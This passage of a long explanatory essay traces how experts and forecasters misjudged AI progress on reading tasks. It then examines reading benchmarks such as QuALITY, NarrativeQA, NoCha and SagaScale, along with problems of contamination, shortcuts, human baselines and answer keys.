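The organisers repeated the survey with almost identical questions in the summer of 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 researchers replied. In his article, Alexander compares their median dates for an even chance with the first group's answers from 2016.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Alexander's date |
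|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

All three dates moved later, although language models had improved a great deal in the meantime. ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed. Of the 32 tasks, Alexander counted nine that machines had managed by 2023, all sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

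Machines had already done some of these tasks by the time of the 2022 survey. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the organisers kept the poker question so that the surveys would match, and the 2022 respondents predicted that machines would reach this level in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future could not concern something machines had already done. That does not explain why they predicted waits of four to ten years for tasks that ChatGPT could do soon afterwards.

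*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the organisers' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks, including the essay, and later for the other 11, including open-ended questions. By then ChatGPT had been answering such questions for almost a year. The method could not produce a date in the past, because the curves the organisers fit to the answers start at the time of the survey. The combined forecast for a task that machines can already do will therefore always be too late, even if most respondents know that machines can do it.

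Expectations for artificial intelligence as a whole changed more clearly. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2023 the date was 2047. In the fourth survey, which the organisers ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

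### Steinhardt's contest on exam questions

Benchmark scores are harder to dispute than judgments about whether an essay deserves a high grade. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with the forecasting company Hypermind on a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The participants were experienced forecasters rather than machine-learning researchers, and they assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores on each benchmark instead of predicting a single number.

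One of the benchmarks was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 had scored about 44% in 2020. Despite its name, MMLU tests knowledge more than reading. Some of the history questions come with a short source text, but most questions have no passage and require prior knowledge of the subject.

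The forecasters' median prediction for the best MMLU score by 30 June 2022 was 57.1%. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla had the best score by that date, 67.5%, which was above the range the forecasters had given a 90% probability. They did even worse on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where they predicted 12.7% and the best system reached 50.3%.

Steinhardt wrote that he had expected less than the forecasters did, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. The 2022 survey, which began just before his deadline, gives some support to that suspicion.

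The forecasters did, however, overestimate the best score on a third benchmark, which measures whether image-recognition systems withstand deliberately altered pictures.

### QuALITY and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A later tournament included QuALITY, a test of reading in the stricter sense. Richard Pang and colleagues at New York University and elsewhere built it from stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than ten times the length of a typical RACE passage but still far shorter than a novel. The questions are multiple-choice with four options.

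Pang and colleagues wanted questions that a reader could not answer by searching for a phrase, so they paid writers to read the whole text before writing questions. Other people then tried to answer each question with only 45 seconds to look through the text. Questions that most of them got wrong went into a harder subset, about half of the test.

| Who answered | All questions | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
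| People with time to read the text | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| Best system in the original paper | 55.4% | 46.1% |

The best early systems could not process a whole text at once. A search program picked out the parts most relevant to the question, and a network similar to BERT chose an answer from those. This approach works badly when the evidence is scattered through a story, or when the question shares few words with the part that answers it.

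In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It focused mainly on the risk of human extinction, but participants also predicted nearer-term outcomes, including the best scores on QuALITY, MMLU and MATH in 2024. The participants included specialists and superforecasters, the latter chosen for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers put participants in teams and encouraged them to challenge one another's reasoning.

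Scores on QuALITY rose quickly. In January 2024 RAPTOR, a system from Stanford University, reached 82.6%, about 20 points above the previous best published result. It grouped related parts of a text, had a language model summarise each group, and then summarised the summaries. GPT-4 then answered questions using a mixture of original passages and summaries. This helped with questions about the whole story, but the score was still about 11 points below the human score.

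In 2025 the institute reviewed the forecasts it could check by then and calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists in AI |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The QuALITY result surprised them least, and the specialists had given it a probability of nearly one half. Across all the questions the institute could check, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' general skill evidently gave them no advantage on language models.

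### Why most errors on text ran the same way

Some of the survey's errors came from respondents who had no settled opinion. Alexander suggests that people asked about an unfamiliar task pick a number of years that sounds right for its difficulty, perhaps five to ten for something moderately hard, and would give the same number whenever they were asked. The first two surveys were six years apart, so a forecast made this way would have moved by six years, while a forecast of a fixed date would not have moved. The forecast for the median task moved by three years.

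This explanation fits some of the reading tasks better than others. Respondents expected factoid questions to take five years in 2016 and still four or five years in 2022. But the estimate for the essay fell from seven years to three, and the estimate for open-ended questions fell from ten to five. Respondents had noticed some of the progress on these two tasks, but not nearly all of it.

This kind of habit explains the contests less well, because forecasters there had a recent score to start from and a reason to think carefully. Their difficulty was that the best score on a benchmark depends on whichever laboratory does best, and one new model can raise it by ten points in a day. A forecaster who extends the average rate of past progress will miss such jumps. A record score also cannot fall, so a disappointing model doesn't offset a surprisingly good one.

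Forecasting websites have had more trouble with AI than with other subjects. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a site that scores its users' predictions. Metaculus did better than a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but its lead was smaller on the 56 questions about AI (0.88 points, against 1.25 for all questions). Alexander notes that the site may have chosen harder questions about AI.

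By Alexander's count, the first group's 2016 forecasts were too early on six tasks and too late on six others. Levermore found that machines had improved faster at writing text and code than the researchers expected, and more slowly at games and robotics. These errors largely cancelled out, which is why the researchers' overall sense of the pace looked so accurate.

Most of the forecasting errors on text were underestimates of progress, but they were not independent. The growth of large language models produced the rapid gains on factoid questions, open-ended questions, essays, MMLU and QuALITY, so a forecaster who underestimated that growth would have been wrong about all of them.

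## Whole novels: reading at book length

QuALITY's stories are about 5,000 tokens long, and a novel is often 25 times as long. To follow a novel, a reader has to remember for hundreds of pages who knows what and why people act as they do. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who objected to the SQuAD headlines in 2018, has argued since 2014 that machines should prove their understanding by following stories, and he has since bet money on whether they can.

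### Marcus's challenge and two wagers

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test, in which people chat with a hidden partner and decide whether it is human. The program relied largely on jokes and evasion. Asked how many legs a millipede has, it replied, "Just two, but Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five."

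Marcus suggested the comprehension challenge as a replacement. He recalled in *Scientific American* that he wanted a program that could "watch any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video" and answer questions about it. In a radio interview published by KAZU (2014), his example was an episode of *Breaking Bad*, which a program could follow only by building up ideas as the story went on. He did not say when he expected a machine to succeed.

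A date came in 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected artificial general intelligence, a machine with the flexibility of a human mind, by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. With Ernest Davis, who had criticised the use of school exams to test machines, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

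- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and "reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc.", going beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate any mathematical proof into a form that a program can check

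Musk would win if machines managed at least three. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa was the first of several people to match the stake, which reached $500,000 within a week. Marcus (2022) and Wadhwa repeated the terms in *Fortune*. Musk did not reply that week, and Marcus later wrote in *superhuman agi is not nigh* that Musk still had not accepted, so no bet is in place.

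Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they wrote together, lists ten tasks, beginning with the film and the novel. The novels must be new and mainstream, and the system may not read reviews. It must answer reliably and go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Judges chosen by both men will decide, and can count a task that nobody has attempted if it is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

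If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of his. At those odds he would need to be right 20,000 ÷ 22,000 = 91% of the time to break even. (Both have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the odds are mainly a statement of Brundage's confidence.)

The outcome of this bet will be a weak measure of how well machines read. Three of the other tasks are to produce Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage loses if machines fail at those three, even if they can follow any novel.

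As of October 2026, the judges do not appear to have ruled on the film or the novel. Users of Manifold, where people bet play money, have given a 96% chance that a machine will meet the 2022 novel criterion by the end of 2029. The user who posted that question, *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, will decide the result without Marcus.

Just over a decade after proposing his challenge, Marcus was unimpressed by the available systems. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he offered to bet that none would come close to people on a carefully made version of it. Nobody had fully built one, and he estimated the cost at $25 million to $50 million. Analyses of a popular programme appear online within hours, so the organisers would need a constant supply of new questions, and people might have to mark the answers by hand. Researchers have had to use cheaper tests, several of them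 on novels.

### NarrativeQA and the context window

In December 2017, a DeepMind team released NarrativeQA, a set of nearly 47,000 questions about more than 1,500 books and film scripts. The team included Hermann and Kočiský, who had made the CNN and Daily Mail questions. The people who wrote the NarrativeQA questions saw only a summary of each story, but in the harder version of the test the system had to answer from the full text.

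A summary often states in one sentence what a book shows over several chapters. Suppose a summary says a woman marries for money, and the question is why she marries. The novel may never say so, and may only show her asking about the man's estate in one chapter and hiding her debts in another. A program that looks for the question's words will find the wedding but not the reason for it.

The networks of the time could not take in a whole book. Recurrent networks such as BiDAF tended to lose information from far back in a long text. BERT, which came out a year later, accepted at most 512 tokens. Each of its layers compares every token with every other, so for a text of *n* tokens

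comparisons per layer = *n*²

Comparing each token with every token in the text takes about 262,000 comparisons for 512 tokens and about 16 billion for a novel of 127,000 tokens, some 60,000 times as many. Developers therefore used a search program to choose passages, as they later did for QuALITY.

A language model's context window is the most text it can process at once, including the question. By mid-2024 the window was 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench*, a test updated in July 2026, lists a million tokens for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most novels are much shorter than that, so a developer can now supply the entire book without first searching it for relevant passages.

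NarrativeQA became much easier as models' context windows grew. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, count it among the tests no longer adequate for current models. Developers of search methods still use it, as in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025).

### Finding one planted sentence

A model that accepts a whole novel does not necessarily use all of it. The usual check is the "needle in a haystack" test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester inserts a sentence somewhere in a long text and asks the model about it. For example, the tester might put "The gardener's favourite number is 41" in the middle of a history of shipbuilding, then ask what the gardener's favourite number is.

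Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, give three reasons why success on this test shows little about understanding. The evidence is never longer than the planted sentence. That sentence is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find. Hardly anyone needs to find such a sentence in practice. The question about the gardener also repeats the words of the planted sentence, so even the word-matching program from MCTest might find it.

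Dilmegani's test is a more practical kind of lookup. The model has to find a particular figure in a long text, compare it with a claim, and accept or reject the claim. It has to be precise, but once it has found the figure it can ignore the rest of the text. That isn't always possible with a question about a novel, because the reason for a character's lie, for example, may not be in any one place.

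### How NoCha works

Karpinska and colleagues built NoCha ("a novel challenge") to test this second kind of reading. They wanted novels that language models had not already seen. Earlier tests used books that are freely available online, along with summaries and essays about them. In one such test, the main characters' names had been changed, much as Hermann's team had done with news articles. But when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered books, it identified the originals and worked out which names had changed.

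NoCha therefore uses 63 novels published in 2023 and 2024, plus four classics. The books average 127,000 tokens, or about 98,500 words. The team recruited 23 people who had already read some of the books, rather than paying people to read particular ones. These readers wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. In about 30% of the pairs, a language model had drafted one of the two claims. The set of 1,001 pairs cost $3,330.

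NoCha's website gives a pair of claims about Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character named Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her skills, while in the false claim she can. To tell which is true, the reader has to know that the "key" is really a cure for a poison and opens no portal.

The model receives the whole book and one claim from a pair, and has to explain its reasoning and answer true or false. It receives the other claim separately, and earns credit only if it gets both right.

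On single claims, guessing scores 50%. On pairs it scores

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

and a model that answers "true" every time scores zero. If a model judges 80% of single claims correctly and its errors are independent, it gets

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of the pairs. A score on pairs therefore looks worse than a score on single claims for the same ability.

The human score is for single claims. Six new readers, one for each of six books, judged 152 claims and agreed with the original label on 148, or 97.4%. If their errors were independent, they would get about 95% of pairs right. They had chosen to read the novels, so the score may overstate how well readers in general would do, but it shows that the claims were clear to people who knew the book.

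### GPT-4o's 55.8%

The table shows the results for the six commercial models in June 2024 and for Command R, the best of the models anyone could download. Command R did better with a simpler prompt.

| Model | True claims | False claims | Both claims in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
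| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| Command R | 74.4% | 44.3% | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The models did not all attempt the same pairs. Some books were too long for GPT-4o, and the two Gemini models refused to answer in about 48% of cases, probably because of copyright. But the six commercial models ranked in the same order on the 354 pairs they all attempted, where GPT-4o scored 58.2%.

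GPT-4o attempted 617 pairs of claims. It got both claims right in 344 pairs, one right in 258 and neither right in 15 (calculated from the published counts). Getting exactly one right means giving both claims the same verdict, so in 258 of its 273 failures, the detail that distinguished the two claims did not change GPT-4o's answer. It reversed the correct verdicts in only 15.

An earlier release of GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on the standard planted-sentence test and averaged 89.6% on eight variations of it. Its score on NoCha was only 40.2%, partly because of the scoring method. It was right on 68% of single claims, which is still much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to its perfect score on the standard planted-sentence test.

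### Where the models of 2024 went wrong

For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book was needed to check the claims. The last column below is for GPT-4o when it received only the 50 excerpts that a search program ranked highest, on average 17% of the book.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Commercial models with the whole book | GPT-4o with 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
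| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The first row covers only 15 pairs, so its figures are rough. The third column averages several models, most of them weaker than GPT-4o, so the last two columns do not show that excerpts work better than the whole book. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with the excerpts over all the pairs. On the pairs that all the commercial models attempted, it scored 51.0% with the excerpts and 58.2% with the whole book, a gain of only about seven points from six times as much text.

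Extra text could also lower scores. Four of the books were collections of short stories, so the team could give a model either the whole collection or just the story a claim was about. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, while the Gemini models lost much less.

The commercial models' scores also varied by type of novel, averaging 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. The speculative books were the longest, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because the historical novels were longer than the contemporary ones and still easier. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that a model can use what it already knows about the world when the setting is realistic, but has to learn the rules of an invented setting from the book.

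Some errors involved the kind of question Marcus had in mind. In Benjamin Stevenson's mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, a publisher named Wyatt apologises to the narrator because he believes that one of his authors wrote a nasty review. GPT-4o rejected this claim because the book later reveals that someone else was behind the review. It had found the relevant facts but misread Wyatt's motive, which depended on what he mistakenly believed at the time.

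A correct verdict did not guarantee a correct reading either. GPT-4o rightly rejected a claim that the same book gives no early hint of how the first victim dies, but it cited a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon from the prologue as evidence. Those details belong to a general description of how mysteries begin, and the victim was poisoned. The real hint was the narrator's remark that the idea for the book came from a drink with the man.

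Three members of the team checked the explanations for books they had read. Even when the verdict was correct, the explanation contained an error in 21.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each percentage is based on fewer than 80 claims. A model's written explanation may also differ from whatever led it to the answer, but a teacher who got these explanations from a pupil would doubt whether the pupil had followed the story.

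### Results from 2026

The NoCha team keeps most of the claims private so that developers cannot train on them. The team added 164 pairs of claims from 13 more books in November 2024, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. No NoCha scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2026, so their book-length reading has to be judged from other tests.

The largest of these is SagaScale, from January 2026, with 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, twice the length of NoCha's. Du and colleagues followed NarrativeQA's approach, except that a language model wrote the questions. The model used plot summaries from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike, together with matching passages from the book. The systems being tested were given only the novel.

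Most of these novels are well known, so to deal with contamination, Du and colleagues asked four language models every question without the book and discarded any that at least one model answered correctly. This step accounted for most of the questions they cut from the original 11,584. Afterwards, no model they tested scored above 11.7% without the book. The filter probably also made the test harder than ordinary questions about the same novels, since it removed those that a model could guess.

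Du and colleagues then compared three ways of giving a book to a model:

1. The model received the whole text. If the book did not fit in its context window, the answer counted as wrong.
2. A search program supplied the three passages closest to the question, each 512 tokens long. That is well under 1% of a typical book in the set.
3. The model could run up to eight searches of its own before answering.

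Among books that fitted, models scored on average 10.9 points higher with the whole text than with the single search, and 4.4 points higher than with repeated searches. The best score with repeated searches was 64.8%, and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models all beat that with the whole text. Most of the 12 models still had trouble with very long books, though Du and colleagues single out Gemini 2.5 Pro as the exception. In 2024, GPT-4o had gained only a little from having the whole book, so these models seem to make better use of it, though they all date from 2025 or earlier. Du's team also found mistakes in 5 of the 100 questions it checked, so even a perfect reader would probably lose a few marks.

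With NoCha and SagaScale, it is hard to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the story. Fiction.liveBench, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, has 36 questions about 30 stories from an online writing community. Its makers cut each story to several lengths but keep the details that matter, so a model gets the same question with more or less text. The questions depend on the order of events, what the characters know and what the author only implies.

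*Narrative World Model* (2026) tests ways of finding information in long fiction. It puts 176 questions to two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with different selections of text.

| What the model received | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The right chapter | 100% | 99.4% |
| Results from the paper's own search method | 89.8% | 84.1% |
| Results from an ordinary search | 17.6% | 17.6% |

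The two models made one mistake between them when given the right chapter. With an ordinary search they got more than four in five questions wrong, so nearly all of the errors came from the search rather than the reading. Claude Opus 4.8 had helped to vet the questions, which may have removed some that it would have found hard. Gemini's almost identical score makes it unlikely that the questions just suited Anthropic's models, but the vetting could still have removed questions that are hard for both.

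These results are much better than those of 2024, when the commercial models got only 59.8% of NoCha's pairs right even where one or two sentences could settle the claims. However, they do not cover the largest group of NoCha's claims, almost half of the pairs, in which the evidence is spread over the whole novel. The models were given a chapter that someone had already picked out, and no single chapter would be enough for those pairs.

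## What a high score shows and what it does not

By 2026, language models had passed the published human scores on SQuAD and RACE, and one had outscored the highest-scoring applicants admitted to the University of Tokyo. Such scores are evidence of good reading only if a model that reads poorly could not have achieved them. Researchers have checked this by removing parts of the tests, searching training data for the questions, and re-examining the human scores and the answer keys.

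### Removing the passage or the question

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton trained neural networks on five collections after making either the question or the passage useless, so that the networks could learn only from what was left. To remove the question, they gave each passage a question chosen at random but kept the original answer. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them.

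| Test | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, missing nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |

Who-did-What removes a person's name from the first sentence of a news article and supplies a second article about the same event. There are three or four names to choose from, so guessing would score about 29%, but a network that never saw the right question scored 52.2%. The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and supplies the 20 sentences before it. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, a simpler network did slightly better without those 20 sentences than with them.

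The fifth collection, bAbI, has 20 kinds of question about very simple stories generated by a program. On one kind, a network scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with both the question and the story. On another, it scored 60% from the story alone and 39% with both.

SQuAD does best in this comparison, and Kaushik and Lipton praised its design, but part of its advantage comes from the format. A SQuAD system has to mark a phrase in the passage, so a network given a scrambled passage has almost no way of finding the right one, however easy the original question was. A large drop in score when the passage is scrambled also doesn't show that the system understood the original. A program that matches words needs both the passage and the question too, and Jia and Liang's misleading sentences had already fooled such systems on SQuAD.

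A shortcut can also be a single word. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a system reads an argument and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. One argument is that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT came close to the human score on this test, but a research group then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement. When the group changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

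Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that any test may contain patterns that a large enough model can exploit and people cannot see. No score could disprove this. But BERT was trained on questions by the same people who wrote the test, so it could learn their habits. A general language model given a few examples or none has much less chance to do this. The greater risk with such a model is that its training data included the test.

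### Has the model seen the questions?

The most direct check is to search the training data for the wording of the test. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated

share found = pieces that occur in the web text ÷ all pieces

If an item has 40 pieces and 34 of them occur somewhere in the collection, the share is 85%. Items at 80% or more count as "dirty", and those below 20% as "clean". SQuAD was among the worst affected of the 24 benchmarks checked, with contamination of up to 40%. For tests with a passage, the search covered only the passage, not the question. Since SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, the figure gives little evidence of whether its answers were also on the web.

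Test text in the training data may have added about a point to the score of HRM-Text-1B, the small 2026 model with an F1 of 82.3 on DROP. Its developers searched the data for runs of 13 tokens from the test, and *HRM-Text* reports that the model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions without any overlap.

 The search described in *HRM-Text* (2026) would have missed paraphrased or translated questions, so the true effect could be somewhat larger.

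*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a deliberate attempt to cheat, in which researchers trained a small model on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete mathematics and science tests. The model averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and 61.2% for one trained on 1.2 million examples without the tests. A larger model might memorise more, so cheating could raise scores by more than the 10.8 points seen here.

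Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it. But they can compare a model's results on questions from before and after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from dated medical cases, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoff. The largest fall was only 3.99%, and some of it may be due to new medical knowledge the models lacked. Missing knowledge matters less in a reading test, because the passage supplies the facts.

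Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the result of such a comparison depends on how researchers write the questions. They used mathematics and physics papers from a period of 26 months and made two kinds of question from them:

- For gap-filling questions, they removed terms from a paper's summary and left the rest of the wording unchanged. Three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoff, and three newer ones 0.7 to 2.3 points lower.
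- For rewritten questions, a language model turned a theorem from the paper into a problem with at least five steps. Across eight models, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on average after the cutoff.

The models had apparently memorized some of the wording, which helped only when the question repeated it. A score that stays steady across the training cutoff therefore does not show that the training data was clean. But it suggests that rewording a question removes much of the benefit of training on the source, which is a good reason to reword old tests.

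These effects range from about one point to eleven, which is enough to change the order of models that score within a few points of each other. They are far too small to explain a rise like the one on RACE, from 44% to 91%, although nobody outside the companies can measure the effect for most leading models.

### Who the humans were

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined the human scores that systems had supposedly beaten. By then the human score ranked 30th on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard and 21st on RACE's. Much of their analysis concerns SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, including several reading tests.

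On most of these tasks, people and systems did not answer the same set of questions. In BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, about 3% of the test, while one leading system scored 92.4% on the whole test. The usual margin of error for 89% on 100 questions is about six points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead could be due to chance in which questions people received.

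Pay and preparation varied just as much. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on BoolQ and several other tasks earned $23.75 and had to pass a training round. For another reading task, MultiRC, the pay is unknown and people got 18.2% of the answers wrong. Declerck and colleagues recommend training and motivating the human readers properly and publishing each person's answers, so others can calculate the best and worst individual scores as well as the average.

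They concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and no proper evidence that people were still better. Their criticism applies to paid workers with little at stake, not to applicants who have spent years preparing for the University of Tokyo's exam. The comparison with those applicants is therefore much harder to dismiss, although the exam tests much besides reading.

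### Why a perfect reader would not score 100%

Declerck and colleagues also found mistakes in the answer keys. One MultiRC question is about what changes the motion of a moving object. The key lists "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect, so anyone who treats the two answers alike gets one wrong.

A simple calculation shows how such faults lower the highest score that reading alone can achieve. Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, and *a* the share with *m* equally good answers, of which the key accepts only one:

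ceiling = 1 − *w* − *a* × (1 − 1 ÷ *m*)

If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong and another 6% of the questions have two good answers, a perfect reader can expect to score 1 − 0.04 − 0.06 × 0.5 = 93%. A system that scores 96% on this test has probably learned which answers the key tends to favour, as the best systems on RACE may have done. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) similarly warns that when a system's score is higher than the rate at which people agree with one another, the test probably contains patterns unrelated to meaning.

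An answer that differs from the key is not always a mistake. Two careful readers can disagree about why a character lied, and a key based on a majority vote includes only one of their answers. Declerck and colleagues suggest comparing each system's answers with those of several groups of readers. That would be fairer, but it would replace the single number that makes a leaderboard easy to follow.

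### What should a reader know after a story?

Correcting the answer keys and the human scores would not show whether the questions were worth asking. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that test makers had been choosing questions for their difficulty, without first deciding what a reader ought to know. They compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look hard.

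Their alternative starts with a list of what anyone who has understood a story must be able to say. Psychologists have found that readers keep track of four things, and each becomes a group of questions:

- where people and things are as the story goes on
- what happens, and in what order
- how one event physically causes another
- how beliefs, wishes and feelings lead characters to act

In their example, it is raining when Allie arrives. Rover the dog runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back inside. A full answer to why he went back explains why he didn't stay outside. He would get wet there, whereas inside he would stay dry, which most dogs prefer. The list also includes where Rover is at the end, which few people would think to ask because the answer is so obvious. Davis had already complained that school exams leave out such obvious questions.

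The team tried the idea on two stories from RACE. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions in groups, with the questions in each group asking for the same information in different words. They gave the questions to XLNet, which scored 81.75% on RACE itself, and to two colleagues without technical degrees.

| | XLNet | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| Every version of a question | 20% | 93% | 4% |

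Two stories are a very small sample, and the team wrote wrong options that would attract a word-matching program. XLNet dates from 2019, and 2026 models would very probably do much better. But the experiment shows that a system could get four out of five exam questions right and still fail most of a systematic set on the same kind of story. Dunietz and colleagues also call their list a minimum, since it leaves out, for example, a story's message.

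### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem because nobody can measure personality or intelligence directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues applied the idea to 445 language model benchmarks. A team of 29 specialists reviewed the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

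About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and only 16% used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing results. (The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately.)

Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any other skill that could affect the score. For a reading test, this means running the system without the passage, as Kaushik and Lipton did. Bean and colleagues also warn against reusing exams without checking what the examiners assumed. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good mark does not show that a model can handle harder ones.

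Scores on several tests can provide further evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two conditions that a group of tests should meet. Tests of the same ability should give similar rankings, and they should agree with one another more than with tests of something else. In the simplest statistical model, each score has two parts:

score = loading × ability + error

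The loading is the strength of the link between the ability and the score. If scores are on a standard scale and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests of the same ability is the product of their loadings. Two reading tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. If the second test were a mathematics test instead, the correlation would be that product times the correlation between reading and mathematical ability. If the two abilities had a correlation of 0.5, the tests would have a correlation of 0.36.

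If reading and mathematics scores were as closely correlated as two sets of reading scores, the tests would be measuring some general ability. This is a real possibility for language models, because the same growth in size and training raised their scores on reading, knowledge and mathematics together.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Some researchers think no score on a written test could show that a language model understands, because such models learn only from text. Bender and Koller distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention concerns something outside language. Understanding "Open the window!" means recovering the speaker's intention, and they argue that a model trained only on text has nothing to connect the words to.

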